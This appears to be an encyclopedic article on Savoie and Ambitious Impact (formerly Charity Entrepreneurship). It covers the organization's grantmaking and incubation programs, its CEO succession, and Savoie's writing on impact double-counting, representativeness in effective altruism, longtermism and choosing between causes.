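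Impactful Grantmaking, a course for people who give money away, started in 2023 and became AIM Grantmaking. AIM said it could influence up to $10 million in its first year, though some of those grants might have been just as good without the course. A Research Training Program followed. AIM also ran Effective Giving Incubation with Giving What We Can, aiming to launch four to six fundraising organizations in 2024.

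AIM also works with funding circles, in which donors consider proposals together. Its Seed Network, which predates the renaming, shows members four to eight new charities twice a year. Each member decides what to fund, and most give between $10,000 and $200,000 a year. Another circle, Meta Charity Funders, supports meta-charities. The EA Forum lists Savoie as a co-author of that circle's call for proposals and its report on past grants, both from October 2025.

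AIM has an Amplification Fund for charities that have outgrown seed money but are too young for large institutional funders. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $750,000 over three years for the fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Ambitious Impact — Amplification Fund*.

AIM also added Founding to Give, which trained people to start companies and give away much of the proceeds. Over 3,000 people applied for its two rounds. AIM chose 38 founders, who launched 24 startups and pledged to donate half of any money they made from selling them. In June 2026 AIM said it would not run another round for now. It had concluded that the best versions of the program would need different skills and contacts from its own, and that AI had made the success of new software companies even harder to predict. The pledges may still lead to donations, but only if founders sell their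 companies.

This was a partial retreat from the 2024 strategy. AIM said it wanted to focus more on incubating charities, and it planned three incubation rounds for 2026 instead of the usual two. The 2024 argument about limited funding still influenced its plans, though, since one of the three rounds was for organizations that improve philanthropy.

### Founder or chief executive

In 2025, after about seven years as chief executive, Savoie announced plans to step down and become a board member about nine months later. The main reasons were AIM's stability, Savoie's counterfactual impact there, and a better fit for founding organizations than for running them. The timing fits Savoie's expectation that a new charity would depend on its founders for three to eight years.

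The third reason is the subject of Savoie's essay *Founder vs. CEO*. A founder does nearly everything and spends much of the day on problems nobody has solved for them. As the organization grows, the work shifts to managing people, winning agreement from staff and the board, and improving existing solutions. Founders need creativity, grit and a tolerance for risk, while chief executives need patience, consistency and the ability to delegate. Savoie describes founders as "spiky", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others, and thinks making them more well-rounded can waste what made the young organization good.

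The essay divides growth into three stages:

- With about 3 to 9 people, everyone reports to the co-founders and fits around one table. Strategy can change in a conversation.
- With 10 to 20, the founders need middle managers. Full agreement becomes impractical, and rules and internal competition appear. Jobs also become safer and better paid, and it gets easier to raise money and hire specialists.
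- With more than 20, systems guide most of the work and staff may not know what other teams are doing. The leader adjusts the machine and deals with errors after they happen. Losing one employee is no longer a crisis.

Savoie prefers the first stage. Charity Entrepreneurship now lists 18 staff, which puts AIM near the top of the second. Headcount is only a rough guide, since Savoie found that the big changes came whenever AIM added a layer of management, and that AIM already felt like a large organization in some ways.

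The essay is convincing as an account of one person's preferences, but its general claim has less support. Savoie notes that half of business founders are no longer chief executive after three years, and that typically half of the founders of AIM's charities leave within five. These figures don't show how many founders were badly suited to the later role, because some leave after falling out with a partner, closing their charity, or finding a better job.

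Ambitious Impact (AIM) took applications for CEO until 10 August 2025. In *Recommendations for CEO*, a form for suggesting candidates, AIM asked for someone who knew its network well, communicated well and led with little ego. AIM preferred a candidate in London but would accept a remote worker who spent at least three months a year there. The board considered over 100 people, including outsiders, staff and graduates of the incubation program, according to AIM's *Announcing the new AIM CEO!* (2025).

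AIM chose Kagel, who had run the incubation program as chief programs officer for a year and a half and had filled almost every other role there before that. Kagel had previously advised nonprofits on how to organize themselves and managed growth plans for more than 400 businesses at Google. This background is close to that of the chief executive described in Savoie's essay. So far Kagel has talked about ideas that can reach whole countries, often through governments, where AIM's usual small charities struggle to grow. It is too early to tell whether the change has made AIM more effective.

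### Trustee and consultant

Savoie did take up the board seat. AIM's current team page, which includes a staff member who joined in May 2026, lists Savoie as one of six trustees. Sarek is another, and two more co-founded the Fish Welfare Initiative and the Shrimp Welfare Project, both AIM charities. All four know the work very well, but a board made up mostly of AIM's founders and graduates may be slow to question the model.

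The page also calls Savoie a co-founder of Elevate Philanthropy. Savoie announced Elevate in *My Career Plan*, which describes it as an independent consultancy for philanthropists, with projects of 30 to 300 hours each. Savoie wants every project to be very valuable to at least one client and useful to two or three others. For example, Elevate might design an evaluation system for one foundation and publish the method so others can copy it. If a donor wanted advice on a cause area, Savoie would rather build a service that matches donors with advisers than give the advice personally.

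Savoie expected a team of three to six people and perhaps 10 to 20 projects a year, which would keep Elevate in the first stage described in the essay. Savoie chose to make Elevate independent, thinking that work meant for many organizations would be harder to do from inside one of them. Demand seemed strong, with more work on offer than Savoie could take on in the first six months.

According to the plan, each of the first projects should do more good than the most money Savoie could expect to earn by founding a company, the next best option. The plan doesn't include a calculation for this, and a reader asked how Savoie had worked it out. It also doesn't name any clients, so Elevate's results are still unknown.

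## Savoie's public writing on effective altruism

AIM, its charities and their funders can all count the same lives saved. Savoie wrote about this problem in *Triple counting impact in EA*, published in May 2018, a month before he announced the incubator. It opens with a story from the book *Epic Measures*. In the 1990s, teams at the World Health Organization each used their own methods to estimate deaths from particular diseases. A staff member added up the figures for malaria, diarrhea, tuberculosis and measles in one poor country and got more than 100% of all deaths there. Colleagues and managers mostly dismissed the problem. The solution was a new project outside the organization, the Global Burden of Disease Study.

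### Four organizations and one donor

Savoie thought EA organizations were making the same mistake with donations. Suppose someone discovers EA through Charity Science, reads the blogs of Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, signs the giving pledges that both promote, and then donates $1,000 to GiveWell. Each of the four organizations spent $500 to reach this person, and each counts the whole gift, so each reports a return of 2:1. Together they spent $2,000 and claimed $4,000 in donations, but the donor gave only $1,000, so the movement got back 50 cents for each dollar it spent.

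Charity Science was Savoie's own organization, and it was also involved in the other example, Fortify Health. Fortify Health's founders, its early donors and Charity Science could each claim all the credit for the charity, because it might not have existed if any one of them had been missing.

Savoie proposed three remedies. Organizations could publish their impact data and methods so that others could check them. They could also agree on common rules, for example on whether hiring someone counts as a career change, and donors could insist on seeing the data before giving. The third remedy was independent evaluation. Savoie had the most faith in it, but expected that understanding one organization well would take months or years of full-time work. The results would also depend on how much the evaluators valued each cause.

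One commenter thought Savoie had misunderstood counterfactual impact. Suppose Darren gives $1 million to effective charities only because of Giving What We Can, which recruits nobody else. Without Darren, the charities would get $1 million less, so his impact is $1 million. The same is true of Giving What We Can. If both were absent, the charities would still get only $1 million less. Both individual figures are correct, but adding them is a mistake because each compares the real world with a different imaginary one.

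That is right, but the four organizations in Savoie's example have still spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. A second commenter argued that the real point was coordination, and gave an example. Anna and Bob have $600 each. Anna can give to The Life You Can Save or to the Against Malaria Foundation, and Bob can give to Giving What We Can or to the same malaria charity. A third person, Casey, will give the malaria charity $1,000, but only if both outreach groups get their money. The malaria charity would receive:

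| | Bob funds outreach | Bob funds malaria nets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna funds outreach | $1,000 | $600 |
| Anna funds malaria nets | $600 | $1,200 |

If Anna expects Bob to fund outreach, she should do the same, because switching alone would cut the total from $1,000 to $600. Bob can reason the same way. Both have calculated their counterfactual impact correctly, but they achieve $200 less than they could by planning together. The first commenter accepted this and agreed that coordination was probably the main point.

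A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that cases like Fortify Health's are uncommon. Without Charity Science, Fortify Health's founders might have started a similar charity or done something else valuable. 80,000 Hours therefore rarely claims more than 30% of the impact of an event or career change, and usually assumes that it only made the change happen six months to four years sooner. This makes overcounting less likely, though four organizations claiming 30% each would still claim 120% in total. With this discount, each organization in Savoie's example would also count only $300 of impact for the $500 it spent, and so would see that it was losing money.

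Other readers suggested dividing the credit by Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each participant's contribution across every order in which the participants could join. If the gift depends on all four organizations, each gets credit for a quarter of it, or $250. The shares always add up to the total, but they can mislead a donor. A commenter from Founders Pledge imagined 100 groups campaigning for a policy when any 50 would be enough. Equal shares give each group 1% of the credit, although the policy would still have passed if any one of them had stayed out. Founders Pledge had asked policy groups how much credit they deserved and got answers like "40%", but found it more useful to ask when the policy would have passed without them.

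A donor needs to know what would happen without the gift, which can depend on how other organizations respond. Suppose GiveWell spends $6 on research, The Life You Can Save spends $6 promoting it, and together they raise $10 that neither could raise alone. Paying for the promotion is worthwhile if GiveWell will do the research anyway. If GiveWell does the research only because someone will promote it, the full cost is $12 and the project loses money. One reader pointed out that the project could still be worth funding if GiveWell's $6 comes from a donor who would otherwise have wasted it.

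### Who speaks for the movement

In another post from 2018, *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it*, Savoie argued that material presented as speaking for all of EA should reflect what a broad range of its members think. Savoie thought much of this material favored the far future, and AI in particular.

The first example was the *EA Handbook*, published by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Savoie quoted a reader who found that AI took up 45.7% of the pages about causes, and that more than half of each article on poverty and animals explained why someone might not choose that cause. The second was EA Global, the movement's main conference, also run by CEA. The third was the claim that EA as a whole had plenty of money, which Savoie considered true only of far-future work. The last was support for local groups, which Savoie described as tightly controlled and focused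 on producing members who care about AI and the far future.

Savoie also named places that represented the movement well, including the EA Forum, the Wikipedia article on EA and the book *Doing Good Better*.

EA Global is the only one of the four with competing counts. For the 2018 talks, Savoie counted 3 hours on global poverty, 4.5 on animals and 11.5 on existential risk. The conference's curator replied with percentages of all talks, including 18% on "meta" topics and rationality, 7% on government and policy, and 14% on other subjects. The last column below leaves out those categories to make the two counts easier to compare.

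| Cause | Savoie's hours | Share of those hours | Curator's share of all talks | Curator's share of these three causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poverty and health | 3 | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Animals | 4.5 | 24% | 21% | 35% |
| Existential risk | 11.5 | 61% | 25% | 42% |

Leaving out the other categories reduces the gap between the two counts on existential risk from 36 percentage points to 19. Both counts have one and a half times as much on animals as on poverty, so the remaining disagreement is about existential risk. If every talk had been classified the same way in both counts, existential risk talks would have to be more than twice as long as the others to explain the remaining gap.

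More likely, Savoie counted some talks as existential risk that the curator put elsewhere. But even if all the policy and "other" talks were about existential risk, existential risk's share of the three causes would rise only to 57%. Some of the difference must come from the length of the talks or from how Savoie and the curator classified "meta" talks. Savoie left the general ones out of the count but said that many were really about existential risk.

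The curator thought the conference had become more representative. Across the four events in 2017 and 2018, existential risk made up 20% of talks and animals 15%. Both had higher shares in 2018 than in 2017, while poverty and health stayed at about 14%. These figures support Savoie's complaint about poverty better than the one about animals.

Savoie suggested three possible solutions:

- Anyone could publish an EA handbook or run an EA event with whatever focus they liked. Popular material would spread, but a group with an unusual agenda could misrepresent the movement.
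- Anything presented as representing EA could have to give at least 20% of its space each to existential risk, animals and poverty. This would be harder to abuse, but the right shares are difficult to set and would change as new causes appeared.
- Organizations that build the movement could stay neutral between causes and consult each other before holding events or publishing. Many of the established ones already favored a cause, so this would be hard to enforce.

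The 2018 conference shows how awkward the second rule would be. By the curator's count, poverty would fail with 14% of all talks, but would pass with 23% if only talks on the three causes are counted. By Savoie's count of hours, it would fail with 16%.

CEA staff accepted some of the criticism. The *Handbook*'s editor apologized for not consulting more people, not making clear that CEA had chosen the contents, and including too little engaging material on poverty and animals. A new edition was in preparation. The curator admitted that the choice of speakers on animal issues in 2015 and 2016 had been poor, and described a new advisory board of about 25 people from outside CEA. Readers asked who was on it, but the curator wanted to check with the members before naming them.

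The claim about local groups held up less well. A CEA employee who had helped start the Boston group, writing in a personal capacity, asked what was tightly controlled, since anyone could start a group without permission or money. Savoie replied that, to Savoie's knowledge, nobody had been told which cause to choose, but that group organizers reported social pressure and thought far-future groups were more likely to get funding. This claim is narrower and rests on private conversations.

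It is also unclear whose views EA material should represent. Savoie favored a large survey of members and accepted that more experienced people might deserve more weight. One reader suggested weighting each person by the square root of their karma, the points users earn on the EA Forum. Savoie objected that the staff of New Incentives, a charity running cash transfers in Nigeria, were too busy to post much. He preferred an index that also included years of involvement, weekly hours and the share of income donated.

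In May 2020 a post on the same forum reported new data suggesting that the leaders' priorities matched those of the movement's core. If so, the leaders were not imposing views that committed members rejected. But Savoie had warned in 2018 that people who cared about other causes might stop coming to EA Global, and a later survey of attendees would then make existential risk look more popular than it was. Such people could also leave the movement's core, and the core's agreement with the leaders is little evidence of what less involved members think.

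### Longtermism and the limits of expected value

In the April 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, Savoie called effective altruism's shift toward longtermist causes "a worrying trend". Savoie said that people in the far future do matter, but objected to the shift mainly on grounds of evidence.

The host, Spencer Greenberg, set out the usual argument that the future could contain enormous numbers of people, so even a tiny chance of improving it has a huge expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability). Savoie said the probabilities are often guesses and wanted to know how well earlier attempts to influence the future had worked. Even if people agreed on a probability, Savoie would not rely on expected value alone, and would ignore any argument whose evidence falls below a certain threshold, however large the possible benefit.

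The evidence threshold makes a big difference. Suppose a calculation shows that a project is a million times as good as malaria nets. Someone who gives that figure a weight of only 1% would still rate the project about 10,000 times as good and choose it, whereas a threshold could rule it out. But a strict threshold could also exclude work on preventing human extinction, even if that work is extremely valuable, because nobody can run a trial of it. Savoie didn't say how much evidence would be enough. The rule doesn't exclude everything longtermists care about, since Charity Entrepreneurship was looking at pandemic preparedness at the time.

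Savoie instead proposes combining several methods, as Charity Entrepreneurship's researchers do, and choosing options that look good on at least 80% of them. With only three methods, a project that does badly on any one is rejected. In September 2025 Savoie told a reader about a softer approach, which was to discount expected value models according to how uncertain they are, because better evidence usually brings estimates closer to no effect. Savoie would not give up "true" expected value, but doubted that the models capture it.

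The 2023 interview also covered FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's biggest donors before it collapsed in 2022. Savoie wanted the movement to govern itself better, depend less on a few funders and listen to more points of view. Savoie thought it would be a mistake to respond by starting fewer charities, since a failed one typically wastes two founders' time for two years and perhaps half a million dollars. Savoie also thought that work on poverty and animals was less prone to such disasters because its results come in sooner. FTX is a weak example of this, since better accounting could have exposed its problems whichever causes it funded. Savoie's general advice to EAs was to "defer less" to a handful of prominent thinkers.

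Savoie does not appear to have said publicly since 2023 how large a risk AI poses.

### Several causes instead of one

In November 2024 Savoie made a fuller case for supporting several causes in *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization*. Savoie wrote that most of the charity world compares causes too little, while EA often goes too far in looking for a single best one, and that a list of about five would be better.

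The argument depends on how hard the comparison is. Two malaria charities that prevent child deaths are easy to compare. Health charities that treat different diseases need a common measure, such as disability-adjusted life years. Comparing health with income requires a judgment about how much each is worth, and Savoie thought an evaluator could reasonably value income four times as highly as GiveWell does. Comparing shrimp welfare with malaria nets adds questions about what shrimp feel, and Savoie considered this comparison close to impossible.

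A comment on Savoie's later post *Everything is neglected* (2026) estimates that the Shrimp Welfare Project's work on stunning shrimp before slaughter is between 0.00167 and 1,670 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. This millionfold range shows how large the uncertainty can be.

Savoie also quantified the 2018 argument that each area has a limited pool of founders, guessing that charities in one area would start competing for people and money once AIM founded more than three to five a year there. So even if the average animal charity does more good than the average human one, the first human charity may do more than the tenth animal charity. Savoie acknowledged that this reasoning fails if one cause is thousands of times better than another, but thought nobody had shown that. The shrimp estimate makes such a difference hard to rule out, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

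The commenter James Snowden agreed with almost all of this but worried about combining merely plausible assumptions. Snowden had looked at the cost-effectiveness analyses and found it very hard to make therapy look better than malaria nets in places with a lot of malaria. On income, Snowden thought the range of reasonable views was narrower than Savoie implied, and wanted someone to argue that the fourfold weight was actually right. This is a good objection. Savoie's argument is strongest for comparing species and weaker for comparing health charities, where better evidence can settle more of the question.

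Another reader said that a movement can support many causes while each person specializes, because the leading people in a field can achieve much more. Savoie had made a similar point in 2023. Incubators and large funders should spread their efforts, but someone planning a long career may do better by choosing one cause.

### Measured Life

Since leaving AIM, Savoie has continued to write in *Measured Life*, a free Substack newsletter which also published the essay on founders and chief executives. In March 2025, Savoie described it as a "career optimization" newsletter and planned to post only a minority of its articles on the EA Forum. Reletter listed 44 issues of the newsletter in June 2026 and quoted its aim of finding "good enough" answers to questions about life and philanthropy.

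*Everything is neglected*, from January 2026, is about how EAs use neglectedness to compare causes. A cause is neglected if it gets little money or attention, which usually means the next donation can do more. Savoie argues that nearly every cause gets less than it should, so calling one neglected doesn't help a donor choose. Comparing it with some other cause doesn't help much either, because anyone can find one that gets more. Savoie recommends comparing the causes a donor is choosing between, and defining them specifically. "Climate", for example, is too broad because some kinds of climate work get far more money than others.

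Savoie also suggests that donors look for groups at the edge of their concern, because these tend to be more neglected. For someone who cares about people everywhere and has begun to care about farm animals, that might mean chickens or fish. This is a useful shortcut, but donors are also least sure how much these groups matter, so a donor who isn't sure that fish can suffer has to weigh that doubt against the lack of other funding.

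Other posts are about philanthropy as a profession. In *Solving Problems, Not Building Empires* (July 2025), Savoie argues for prioritizing the wider field an organization works in. Savoie announced a book about philanthropy, *Twice As Good!*, in February 2026. On 2 March, Elevate Philanthropy released its first public report, which presents a system for evaluating philanthropic funds. The report makes the method public, as Savoie had in 2018 asked EA organizations to do.
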